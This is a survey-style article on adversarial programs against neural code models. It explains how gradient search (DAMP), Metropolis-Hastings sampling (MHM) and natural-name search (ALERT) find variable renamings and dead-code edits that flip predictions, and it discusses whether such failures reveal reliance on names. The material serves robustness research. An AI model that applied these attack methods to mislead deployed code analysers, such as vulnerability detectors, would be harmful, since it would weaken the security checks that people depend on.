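# What adversarial failures of neural code models show: the features they rely on, or only brittleness

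## Code models, adversarial programs and two readings of a failure

A neural code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts a property of it, or produces text or more code from it. Some are small networks trained for a single task, and others are the large language models that programmers use as general assistants. These models score well on ordinary code, but many give a wrong answer after an edit that doesn't change what the program does. Sometimes renaming one variable is enough. Some researchers treat these failures as evidence of what the model bases its decisions on. Others think they show only that the model is fragile on unusual inputs.

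### What the models do

Much of the early work on these failures concerns models that predict the name of a method (a function that belongs to a class) from its body. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained such a model on about 14 million Java methods. Given a loop that copies an array back to front, the model gives the name `reverseArray` a probability of 77.34%, although the word "reverse" appears nowhere in the code.

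In another task, one use of a variable is missing from a program, and the model picks the correct variable from a handful of candidates. All the candidates have the right type, so a program with the wrong one still compiles but has a bug.

The remaining tasks are closer to what programmers ask of assistants. In summarisation, the model writes an English sentence describing what a piece of code does. In code search, it ranks pieces of code by how well they match an English query. In completion, it is given the beginning of a function and writes the rest, which researchers can run against tests. In vulnerability detection, it decides whether code contains a security flaw. In output prediction, it predicts what a program returns for a given input.

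Summarising a program and predicting its output differ in how much a model can legitimately rely on names. A program's operations determine its output, whatever the variables are called, but a good summary also conveys what the programmer was trying to do. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, studied both tasks together for this reason.

### How a program reaches the network

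A network computes with numbers, so software first cuts the program into tokens (names, operators, brackets, or fragments of these) and replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. Training adjusts these vectors to help the network predict the right labels in the training code, and it treats variable names like any other token. In code2vec, each whole name has its own vector, so newArray and oldArray start out as unrelated symbols even though both contain "Array".

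Many models also receive the program's syntax tree, which records its grammatical structure and has names and constants at its leaves. The code2vec network represents this tree as triples (x, p, y), where x and y are two leaves and p is the path between them. The network turns each triple into a vector cᵢ and gives it a weight αᵢ, with the weights summing to one. The weighted average v = α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ represents the whole method. The network then compares v with a learned vector for each method name in its vocabulary and converts the comparisons into probabilities. Renaming a variable changes every triple that has the variable as a leaf, but leaves the paths p unchanged.

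Graph networks start from the same tree and add further links. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020), for example, an extra link joins two uses of the same variable. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) describes one such network, GGNN, which the later attacks on the blank-filling task also use. A language model usually gets only the sequence of tokens and has to infer the structure from it. Each of these models has access to both structure and names, and we cannot tell from its design alone how much an answer depends on either.

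### The two roles of a name, and edits that use them

A compiler uses a local variable's name only to tie each use to a declaration, so any other unused label would do as well, but a person also reads the name as a hint about the variable's purpose. *NatGen* (2022) describes these two functions as a formal channel, which compilers and interpreters use, and a natural channel of names and comments, through which programmers communicate. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) calls them the nominal and descriptive roles of an identifier.

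An example from Le and colleagues shows how much a model can rely on names to identify what code is for. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised a Python class as a Minesweeper game when the code contained names such as MinesweeperGame and check_won. When the researchers replaced those names but kept the structure intact, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game.

A compiler ignores the descriptive role, so researchers can change it without affecting the program's behaviour. In image recognition, an attacker can add noise too faint for a person to see. Any change to code is visible, so researchers instead require that the edited program still do the same thing. Such an edit is called semantics-preserving.

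The most common edit that preserves a program's behavior is consistent renaming, which replaces a name at its declaration and at every use. Other edits insert dead code (statements that never run or whose results are never used), rewrite a computation in an equivalent form, or reorder statements that do not depend on one another. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) covers eleven such transformations. The paper also uses cross-entropy, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, to check that the edits did not make the code look less natural. This check is relevant to the objection that edited programs are unnatural, but it measures an average, and an attacker who picks the worst edit for a given model may pick one that does make the code less natural.

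Renaming can also change what a program does. If the new name is already in use, two variables may become one. Some programs look up their own parts by name while they run, a technique called reflection, and they can't find a method under its old name once it has been renamed. If a program calls a function from an outside library, changing the name in the call makes it refer to something else or to nothing. Shen and colleagues restrict their main experiments to names that the code itself defines, leave out cases in which a name can affect lookup at run time, and verify that the syntax tree is otherwise identical after the edit.

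Even a safe renaming guarantees only that the program behaves as before, not that the right answer to the task stays the same. Bielik and Vechev require their edits to preserve the right answer, and call such edits label-preserving. For type prediction, this is a looser condition than preserving behaviour, since changing the constant 1 to 2 alters the program but leaves the type a number. For summaries, preserving behaviour may not be enough. A sorting routine sorts under any names, but a person may be unable to tell what the Minesweeper class is for once its names are removed, and it is debatable how far a model that does no better has failed.

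### The definition of an adversarial program

Let f be a model, c a program that the model answers correctly, and D(c) the set of edits that the experimenter allows on c. An edited program d(c) is adversarial if

d ∈ D(c) and f(d(c)) ≠ f(c).

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) use this definition in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* and credit the set of allowed edits to Bielik and Vechev. An untargeted attack looks for any d that satisfies the definition. A targeted attack fixes a wrong answer w and looks for a d with f(d(c)) = w. Yefet and colleagues allow only one edit, to keep the edited program close to the original, while *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) lets the attacker apply a sequence of k edits.

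The experimenter chooses D(c), which limits what a failure can reveal. If D(c) contains only renamings, every failure will involve names, no matter how sensitive the model is to loops or statement order. Even many such failures are not evidence that the model is more sensitive to names than to anything else. The definition also requires only that the answer change, and doesn't specify why.

### A sorting method that becomes "contains"

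The best-known example comes from Yefet and colleagues, who took a short Java method that sorts an array of integers. Two nested loops compare neighbouring elements and swap any pair in the wrong order, and a variable called swapped records whether another pass is necessary. The code2vec model predicted the method name "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. They then renamed the parameter from array to ttypes, a name they found using the model's gradients, and the model predicted "contains" with a probability of 99.97%.

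The parameter occurs nine times in the method, so this one edit affects many of the paths that the network averages. But it leaves the loops, the comparison and the swap in place, along with the variables swapped and temp, whose names also suggest sorting.

On one reading, the failure shows what the model was already using. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2020), on the web page for the published version of the paper, write that such models "often rely heavily on variable names rather than the underlying program structure". The training data offers a plausible explanation. Alon and colleagues trained code2vec on popular open-source projects, where names are mostly good, and they say that the model learned to exploit them. A name can predict the label very well in ordinary code and still be easy to change. Such a feature is usually called non-robust.

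The other reading is that the failure may reveal little about how the network handles the code people do write, because the edited program is unlike its training data. Hardly any programmer would call an array of integers ttypes in a sorting routine. The code2vec paper also supports this reading. Alon and colleagues warn readers who try their own inputs that the model learned to name the kind of method found in real projects, and that confusing adversarial examples can mislead it.

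### Four claims in one phrase

The two sides disagree about whether the model "relies on names", a phrase that covers several claims. Alon and colleagues, for instance, write that predictions get worse with "uninformative, obfuscated or adversarial variable names", but an uninformative name removes information while an adversarial one adds false information. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, concludes that search models are "heavily dependent" on the words in identifiers, based on a loss of accuracy after anonymising. Yefet and colleagues drew a similar-sounding conclusion from ttypes, but their experiment tested an adversarial name.

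The weakest claim is that the names in a program affect the model's answer. One successful adversarial renaming proves this for that program, and nobody in the dispute denies it.

A stronger claim is that names can overturn an answer that the rest of the program supports. Another stronger claim is that the model depends on names, so that it loses the right answer when they are removed, even if nothing misleading replaces them. A toy calculation helps to separate these two claims. Suppose the model adds up evidence for the right answer over its nearest rival. The rest of the program contributes r, the names contribute n, and the model answers correctly when r + n is positive. (Real networks do not add up evidence this neatly.) Masking the names sets n to zero.

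If a program has r = 1 and n = 3, an edit that moves n to −4 makes the model fail, even though it would have been right with the names masked, since r alone is positive. The new names override the structure, but the model did not need the original names to be right. If instead r = −1 and n = 3, an uninformative name with n = 0 is enough to make the model fail, because the structure never supported the right answer. In this case the model needed the original name, and nothing was overridden. Someone who sees only the wrong answer after the renaming cannot tell which of the two has happened.

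The ttypes example is ambiguous in this way because the edit both removed array and inserted ttypes. In a clearer companion example, Yefet and colleagues added one unused variable, upperhexdigits, and left the sorting method otherwise unchanged. The model then predicted "escape" with a probability of 100%. Since the edit removed no evidence for "sort", the new name must have outweighed all of it.

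Averages over many programs also show that wrong names can badly mislead a model that doesn't need informative names for the task. Shen and colleagues gave several language models the start of a function to complete. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 86.22% of the problems with the original names, 89.37% with placeholders such as var0, and 57.48% with names borrowed from an unrelated program.

The last claim is that wrong answers follow what the names mean. A model could be sensitive to names in an arbitrary way, so that a new name causes errors in no particular direction. Or it could answer as if the code did what the name suggests. Shen and colleagues point out that both would lower accuracy, so a fall in accuracy cannot distinguish them.

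Single examples don't settle the question either. A programmer can see why upperhexdigits might lead to "escape", since code that escapes special characters often writes them as hexadecimal digits. Renaming array to possiblematches changed the prediction from "sort" to "indexOf", which also makes some sense. The link between ttypes and "contains" is harder to explain. In a C# program, a graph network filled a blank with the wrong field after Yefet and colleagues renamed a variable in a different method to scsqbhj, a meaningless string. In the targeted attacks, they chose the wrong answer first and then searched for a name that would produce it, so a sensible-looking match may be partly luck.

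The dispute is over which of the four claims a given failure supports. Someone who thinks these failures show only brittleness can accept that names affect the model's answer and override other evidence in the attacked programs. A failure reveals what the model uses only if the model also relies on names in ordinary code. The claims about need and meaning come closer to this than the other two, but a successful attack doesn't establish either of them.

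## How adversarial programs are constructed

To fool an image classifier, an attacker can compute how the model's error changes with each pixel and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error. The result is still an image. Names in a program can't be changed gradually in this way, because each one is a separate entry in the network's table of embeddings. An attacker could shift the embedding of "array" directly, but the shifted vector would almost never belong to any name. The attacker could then choose the name with the nearest vector, though Yefet and colleagues point out that this name may not be the best replacement.

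The edited program must also compile and do the same thing as before. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, took an attack that replaces words in English sentences and ran it on C and C++ programs. It changed the classifier's answer in 92.5% of cases, but only 11.1% of the resulting programs were valid, so the success rate counting only valid programs was 10.3%. Attacks designed for code start from a list of edits that keep a program valid and differ mainly in how they choose among those edits.

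### Gradient search over names

Yefet and colleagues found the name ttypes with a method called Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP). It requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can compute gradients inside the model under attack or a similar one. DAMP uses the gradient to adjust the program while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights.

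To get a useful gradient for a name, DAMP first writes the name as a one-hot vector v, which has one entry for every name in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current name and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying v by the embedding table gives the same embedding as looking the name up. The multiplication also works for mixtures, such as 0.7 of one name and 0.3 of another, so the attacker can calculate how the model's error would change as v moves away from the current name.

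Let J(θ, c, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on program c, which is low when the model gives answer y a high probability. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer w and takes a step that lowers the loss for w:

v′ = v − η ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, w)

Here η is the step size. In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss for the right answer y instead:

v′ = v + η ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y)

The result v′ is usually a mixture that matches no name, so the attacker takes its largest entry as the new name.

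A small example with invented numbers shows one step. Suppose the vocabulary contains only array, items, ttypes and count, and the attacker wants the sorting method to be labelled "contains". The current name is array, so v = (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppose the gradient of the loss for "contains" is (0.5, −0.2, −1.4, 0.3) and η is 1. Then

v′ = (1 − 0.5, 0 + 0.2, 0 + 1.4, 0 − 0.3) = (0.5, 0.2, 1.4, −0.3).

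The third entry is the largest, so the attacker renames `array` to `ttypes` everywhere in the method and runs the model on the edited program.

The attacker has to run the model because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping one name for another is a large change. If the model still doesn't predict "contains", the attacker computes a new gradient from the edited program and repeats the step. The attacker can also try several of the largest entries at each step. The number of entries is the width of the search, and the number of steps is its depth. For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues set both to two. They needed up to ten steps for one of the graph networks. A whole search took a few seconds at most.

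The graph networks build a name's representation from its characters, so on these models DAMP chooses characters instead of whole names. This is how the search could arrive at a meaningless string like scsqbhj.

A failed search doesn't prove that no name would change the model's answer, since the search takes only a few steps and gradient steps can get stuck. How often a targeted attack succeeds depends heavily on the chosen answer. The formulas don't refer to a name's meaning, so the search picks whichever name has a vector that changes the network's output as the attack requires, whether the network learned that response from sensible associations in its training data or acquired it by accident.

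DAMP can be used to rename a variable or to name an unused variable added to the program, but not to decide whether to swap two statements, because there is no gradient for that choice.

### Sampling without gradients

Many models run on a company's servers, where outsiders can't compute gradients. Zhang and colleagues designed the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM) for this black-box setting, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs, including the probability it assigns to the right answer.

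Each round starts with a random choice of one name that the program defines. The attacker then draws a replacement at random from a list of candidates that the program doesn't already use, renames every occurrence and runs the model. Let p be the probability of the right answer before the renaming and p′ the probability after it. The attacker keeps the renaming with probability

α = min(1, (1 − p′) / (1 − p)).

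If a renaming lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, and the attacker always keeps it. If the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the ratio is 0.5, and the attacker keeps the renaming half the time. Occasionally keeping an unhelpful change prevents the search from getting stuck where no single renaming helps. The rule comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution. After enough rounds, MHM should visit valid programs roughly in proportion to 1 − p, the probability the model assigns to wrong answers.

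Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on two networks that classify programs by which of 104 programming problems they solve. One network takes the program as a sequence of tokens, and the other, ASTNN, takes its syntax tree. MHM changed 71.3% of the first network's correct answers and 92.1% of ASTNN's, although ASTNN was more accurate on unedited programs (98.2% against 92.9%). Names could evidently still override the rest of the program even when the network was given the syntax tree.

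Data preparation may have contributed to this. Before training, the researchers removed comments and replaced all strings and numbers with placeholders. Most of the programmer's own wording that remained was in names, so the network may have learned to rely on them more.

MHM's failures are also harder to interpret than DAMP's. Accepted renamings accumulate, so the final program may have several new names. To find out which of them matters, someone would have to undo the others and run the model again.

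### Restricting the search to natural names

MHM chooses new names without checking whether they suit the code. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which MHM renamed a C parameter from `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The attacked model was built on CodeBERT, a language model that splits names into fragments, so a long name adds several tokens at every use. Yang and colleagues note that these extra tokens alone may significantly affect the output. Such a failure could be due to the name's length and have little to do with its meaning.

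Their own method, ALERT, proposes only names that fit the surrounding code. It is also a black-box attack in that it needs only the output probabilities of the model under attack, but it uses the publicly available pre-trained model on which that model was built. ALERT hides each fragment of a name in turn, uses CodeBERT to guess the fragment from its context, and combines the best guesses into candidate names. It then compares the embeddings of each candidate with those of the original name in the same context. In the experiments, ALERT generated 60 candidates for each occurrence and kept the 30 closest to the original. It replaced the name "buffer" with "queue", which was enough to change the model's answer.

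ALERT next decides which variables to rename first. It replaces one occurrence of a variable at a time with an "unknown" marker and records how far the probability of the right answer falls. The variable's importance score is the sum of these falls over all its occurrences, so a variable that matters little in any one place can still rank high if it occurs often. This ranking step is a small masking experiment that measures the effect of removing a name, whereas the search that follows measures how much damage a replacement can do.

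ALERT's search is greedy at first. It starts with the most important variable and tries all its candidate names. If one changes the model's answer, the attack ends. Otherwise, ALERT keeps the name that most lowers the probability of the right answer and moves on to the next variable.

If its greedy search fails, ALERT starts a genetic search, because a greedy search can miss names that work only in combination. The genetic search maintains a population of lists of renamings, such as a to x and b to y. In each round, it creates new lists by joining parts of two existing ones or by changing one renaming at random, then keeps the lists that most lower the probability of the right answer.

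ALERT changed 53.62% of the correct answers of a CodeBERT vulnerability detector. The greedy search alone changed 49.42%, and a version of MHM that used the same natural names changed 35.66%. These figures depend on the task as well as the search. The detector was only 63.76% accurate on a yes-or-no question, so many of its correct answers may have been close calls that any disturbance could change. On clone detection, where the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, CodeBERT was 96.97% accurate and ALERT changed 27.79% of its correct answers. On the same task, ALERT changed 7.96% of the correct answers of GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also uses information about how data moves through a program.

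Yang and colleagues tested whether the names looked natural by asking four people with computer science degrees and at least four years of programming experience to rate edited versions of 100 short C snippets. ALERT, MHM and the version of MHM with natural names had all succeeded on these snippets. Raters saw each original next to an edited version, with the changed names highlighted, and didn't know which method had produced the edit. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning".

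ALERT's edits received an average rating of 3.95, slightly higher than those of MHM with natural names. The original MHM's average was far lower, though the paper gives it as 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results. All four raters preferred ALERT's names to the original MHM's.

The study weakens the objection that adversarial names are always absurd. But the statement people rated combines two questions, so the ratings can't separate a name that merely looks normal from one that keeps the meaning. People also judged the names one snippet at a time, so the ratings don't establish that the edited programs are typical of the model's training data.

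If replacing a name with a natural one that means nearly the same thing still changes the model's answer, the answer probably depends on the particular word and not just on its meaning. ALERT is therefore better suited to showing that failures occur on plausible code than to showing that models rely on what names mean.

### Choosing the edit and its location

Besides renaming, the attack described in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* can add dead code or a print statement, wrap a method in error-handling code, replace true or false with an equivalent expression, or unroll a while loop by one step. The number of possible edited programs grows very quickly with the number of edits. With eight kinds of edit, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five, not counting the choice of names or strings to insert.

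The attack divides this problem into two parts. It first applies a sequence of edits but leaves a hole wherever the edit needs a new name or string. The result is a program sketch, such as a method with an added print statement whose text is still missing. For each sketch, the attack fills the holes by a gradient step like DAMP's, and it keeps the completed program with the highest loss. The paper also uses this attack for robust optimisation, a form of training that chooses weights w to minimise the average over programs of

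max L(w, q(x), y),

where L is the loss, x a program, y its right label and q(x) the program after a sequence of edits q. The maximum over q is the attack.

To find out how much the gradient contributes, the researchers also filled the holes at random. They tested two networks that predict method names. Seq2seq takes code as a sequence of word fragments, while code2seq uses paths through the syntax tree, much as code2vec does. The table gives the fall in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and extra words in the predicted name. Before the edits, seq2seq scored 37.8 and code2seq 41.4.

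| Edit | seq2seq, random filling | seq2seq, gradient filling | code2seq, random filling | code2seq, gradient filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Replace true or false | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
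| Unroll while loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrap in error handling | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

Unrolling a loop is the only edit without a hole to fill with wording. It has almost no effect on its own, perhaps partly because many methods have no while loop to unroll. The most damaging edits all add wording to the program, and most of them do at least twice as much damage when the attack uses the gradient to choose that wording. An attack that rewrites statements may therefore succeed mainly through the words it inserts. Testing whether a model is sensitive to structure requires edits that change the structure without adding wording.

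In these experiments, the place of the edit was still random. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, optimise the place as well. They write the edited program as

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u.

P is the original program, represented as a list of one-hot vectors that includes positions for possible insertions. The vector z has a 1 at every position the attacker changes and a 0 elsewhere, and u holds the new token for each position. Changing a variable sets z to 1 at every position where that variable occurs. The attacker may change at most k sites, and all occurrences of a variable count as one site.

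Srikant and colleagues let the entries of z and u take any value between 0 and 1, because choosing them directly would mean trying an enormous number of combinations. They then follow the gradient, correcting the values after each step to keep them within the limits. In the most successful version, they update z with u fixed, then u with z fixed. They also average the loss over ten slightly shifted copies of u, because the original loss is so jagged that a single gradient can send the search in the wrong direction. Finally, they treat the resulting values as probabilities and sample a program from them.

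The attack was tested on about 2,800 Python functions whose names a seq2seq model had predicted completely correctly. Using a random token at one random site changed none of the correct words in the predicted names. Choosing the token by gradient, with the site still random, changed 19.87% of them, and optimising both token and site, with averaging, changed 30.25%. With five sites, the last two figures rose to 37.50% and 51.68%.

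The optimised location shows where a replacement does the most harm, not necessarily which part of the program supported the original answer. In the earlier example, the harmful name, upperhexdigits, belonged to an unused variable added where the original program had no code.

### Fixed probes and the worst case

Random tokens had no effect in the experiment by Srikant and colleagues, yet their optimised attack changed almost a third of the words. Both results are accurate descriptions of the same model. An optimised attack estimates the worst case, the highest loss that any allowed edit can cause:

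max L(f(d(c)), y) over all d in D(c).

A fixed probe uses a rule that ignores the model, such as replacing each name with one random name. It estimates an average:

E[L(f(d(c)), y)], for edits d that follow the rule.

Suppose that one name in 10,000 changes a model's answer on a given program. A perfect search finds that name and reports a failure, while random renaming causes a failure once in 10,000 trials on average. If this kind of edit is not too unusual, random renaming is better evidence of the model's usual behaviour, because it measures how often answers fail under the edit rather than whether an answer can fail at all.

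The usual definition of a non-robust feature involves both quantities. Following earlier work on images, Zhang and colleagues consider a task with labels y = +1 and y = −1 and call a feature f useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

This says that the feature agrees with the label on average. It is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed edit of each input:

E[min y · f(x′)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, with the minimum over allowed edits x′ of x.

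An optimised attack is the right way to check the second condition. But a feature can fail that condition because of edits that almost never occur, and the failure doesn't measure how strongly the model uses the feature on ordinary programs.

Whether random renaming counts as a probe or a weak search depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows. Yefet and colleagues gave DAMP and random renaming the same number of tries and counted a success on any of them. With a width and depth of two, DAMP examines up to six names. If one random name changed an answer 10% of the time, at least one of six would do so 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). Random renaming changed about 66% of code2vec's answers, against 94% for DAMP. Because the 66% counts a success on any try, the rate for a single random name is probably lower.

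The natural way to test whether a model needs variable names is to replace them with placeholders such as var0. If placeholders were rare in the training data, the model may do badly partly because they're unfamiliar, so a fall in accuracy can overstate how much it needed the original names.

Borrowing names from another program adds misleading information, whereas placeholders only remove information. A programmer chose each borrowed name, but for a different task. The experimenter picks the other program by a fixed rule, so the names aren't tuned to one model's weaknesses. If accuracy falls much further with borrowed names than with placeholders, as it did for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in Shen and colleagues' experiment, the names' misleading content is the more likely cause. Borrowed names can still produce combinations that no programmer would write, so this test doesn't remove the objection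 that the inputs are unusual.

DAMP, MHM and ALERT all date from 2022 or earlier, and the models they attacked are small by current standards, but similar searches are still used to test models that classify code. In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, a benchmark published in March 2025, Wen, Hu and colleagues compared seven search algorithms and three sources of names, including random names as a baseline, on the pre-trained models CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. Genetic search worked best in 7 of 12 combinations of task and model when it used names that changed the whole program's embedding as little as possible. They then tried the resulting programs on large language models such as ChatGPT, which they had not attacked directly.

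Several of the 2025 and 2026 studies, including *CLARC* and those by Le and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, use fixed edits instead, probably in part for practical reasons. Gradients are usually unavailable for commercial models, and MHM and ALERT need the probability of a single right answer. When the answer is a completed function, many different texts can be correct, and the experimenter checks the model's answer by running tests.

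## The case that failures reveal what a model relies on

A consistent renaming leaves a program's loops, operations and data flow unchanged, so researchers who treat adversarial failures as evidence of what a model relies on conclude that the names must be responsible if the model's answer changes. They also have reason to expect the same dependence in ordinary code, because names help to predict what code does and training reinforces whatever helps prediction. A theory from image recognition connects these two arguments, but nobody appears to have repeated its main experiment on code.

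### Changing only the names

A model that does well on code with good names may not be using them, because such code may also be tidier in other ways. Experimenters get around this by changing the names and nothing else. Write a program as a pair (s, n), where s is its structure and n its names. If

f(s, n) ≠ f(s, n′),

then replacing n with n′ caused the change of answer. This assumes that the model always answers the same input in the same way. If it doesn't, the experimenter has to switch off random sampling or repeat each condition many times.

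Attacks on code typically modify only names that the programmer defined, according to *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026). Shen and colleagues use renaming to diagnose models rather than to attack them. They compare their method to work on natural-language inference that used controlled counterexamples to test whether a model's correct answers came from the intended relation between sentences or from fallible cues such as particular words.

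Replacing a name in a program changes the name's meaning, how familiar it is to the model and often how many tokens it takes up. If the model's answer then changes, at least one of these differences helped cause it, but the test doesn't show which.

### Why training would favour names

The naturalness hypothesis is the reason to expect an effect in ordinary code. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) states that software is "a form of human communication", that large collections of code statistically resemble collections of natural language, and that software tools can exploit the resemblance. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) summarises earlier work by Hindle and colleagues, who proposed that most code people write is fairly simple and repetitive. They trained n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it, and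 used one to suggest code in the Eclipse editor. It saved up to 61% of keystrokes compared with Eclipse's own suggestions.

Programming languages don't require this regularity. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) points out that a programmer writing a simple loop could pick names other than i and n, flip the condition or write the increment differently without changing the meaning. But other people have to read the code, and predictable text is easier to read.

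If programmers choose names to inform readers, the names will correlate with what the code does, and training a network to predict labels does nothing to stop it from using them. Shen and colleagues call the use of such correlations "expected and often beneficial".

One result from Yefet and colleagues connects these correlations to adversarial failures. Alongside their gradient attack, DAMP, they tested a simple baseline called TFIDF, which uses only counts from the training data to choose names. For a wrong answer w, it scores each name v by

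#(w, v) / #(v),

the share of v's occurrences that are in methods labelled w. It then renames a variable to the name with the highest score, and has as many tries as DAMP. When the wrong answer was "mergeFrom", TFIDF produced it for 91% of methods and DAMP for 90%. For "run", the figures were 59% and 48%. TFIDF did better than DAMP on 4 of the 10 wrong answers tested. In these cases, word counts alone were enough to find names that misled code2vec, which is what we would expect if the network had learned the associations from its training data.

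The other targets fit this explanation less well. TFIDF produced "isEmpty" for only 2% of methods, compared with 21% for DAMP. In untargeted attacks, TFIDF changed 46% of answers, while random names changed 66%. A name can therefore cause a failure without being strongly associated with a particular label.

### The definition of a non-robust feature

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents the general theory. It argues that image classifiers are vulnerable because they are sensitive to patterns that do help them classify ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues apply conditions for useful and robust features to code, and these have the same form as the conditions in this theory.

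Ilyas and colleagues count as a feature any function f that assigns a real number to each input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let Δ(x) be the set of changes δ that an attacker may make to an input x with label y. A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on ordinary data, so that E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ clearly above zero, but the worst allowed changes reverse this:

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] < 0, where inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach with δ in Δ(x).

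In this framework, a classifier gives each feature a weight w_f, adds a constant b and answers with the sign of the total:

C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w_f · f(x)).

Ilyas and colleagues use a simple training loss, which separates into one term per feature:

−E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))] = −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[y · f(x)].

Giving weight to a feature lowers the loss in proportion to the feature's usefulness. This loss doesn't depend on Δ(x), the set of allowed changes, so ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training does, because it minimises the loss after the worst change in Δ(x).

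Suppose y is +1 for sorting methods and −1 for others, and both are equally common. A feature based on the parameter's name is either +1 or −1 and matches the label in 80% of methods of each kind, so its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A similar feature based on the loops matches in 95%, for a usefulness of 0.9. Ordinary training rewards a model for putting weight on both features. An attacker who can rename the parameter freely can make the name feature wrong every time, which lowers its usefulness to −1, while the loop feature's usefulness stays at 0.9.

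### A network trained on mislabelled images

To test the theory, Ilyas and colleagues used photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes such as dog, cat and frog. They trained an ordinary network and chose a new class t for each training image. They then changed the image very slightly so that the network would classify it as t, and labelled it t. To a person, the result might look like a normal picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

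In one version, they chose t at random, so the visible content of an image was almost useless for predicting its new label. In the other, they relabeled every class as the next one on the list, so all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible content would make the same shift on the test images and get almost all of them wrong.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
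|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the reduced ImageNet. The slight changes that fooled the first network must therefore have contained patterns that also help classify ordinary images.

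As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with images altered to fool an adversarially trained network. The new network's accuracy fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted labels, so relabelling alone doesn't produce the original result. With shifted labels, the new network gave the shifted label for 65.5% of the test images, so it had mostly learned from visible content.

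They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was 85.4% accurate on normal test images and 48.2% accurate under a weak attack. A network trained the same way on the original images was only 4.5% accurate under that attack.

These results show that at least some adversarial changes work through features that are useful on ordinary images. They also show that a network can learn such features when visible features also predict the training labels. But Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes, and that Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit non-robust features. They also cite Goh, who found that a little of the accuracy with random labels could come from visible features. Visible features can't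 explain the result with shifted labels, because there they predict the wrong class.

The formal definition is weaker than the experimental finding because it would also count a useful robust feature combined with a useless non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues note that a network trained on such combinations would not have passed their test. The accuracies also don't measure how much the first network relied on non-robust features. A new network trained on those features reached 43.7% accuracy, but the first network could also use visible features and may have given them more weight.

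### What would have to hold for code

All of these results concern images. For code, Δ(x) would be a set of edits that preserve the right answer, as in the adversarial training described by Bielik and Vechev. If the attacker may choose any names, a feature f that depends only on names can always be pushed to its lowest value when y is +1 and to its highest when y is −1. With p as the share of programs labelled +1, the feature's average agreement with the label after the worst renaming becomes

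p · min f − (1 − p) · max f.

Since f has mean 0 and isn't constant, its minimum is below zero and its maximum above zero, so the whole expression is negative. Every feature based only on names is therefore non-robust by definition. Researchers needed an experiment to show that useful non-robust features exist in images, but names in code are clearly both useful and easy to change. The open questions are whether attacks succeed through these useful features and how much weight models give them on ordinary programs.

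A relabelling experiment could help test whether attacks reveal what a code model relies on. Researchers would rename variables in each program until a model gave a wrong label t, store the program under t, train a new model on these relabelled programs and test it on unedited code. Good performance would mean that the names found by the attack carry information that also holds in ordinary programs. If the attack chose names like scsqbhj, the new model could learn perfectly which name goes with which label and still fail the test, because real code hardly ever contains such names.

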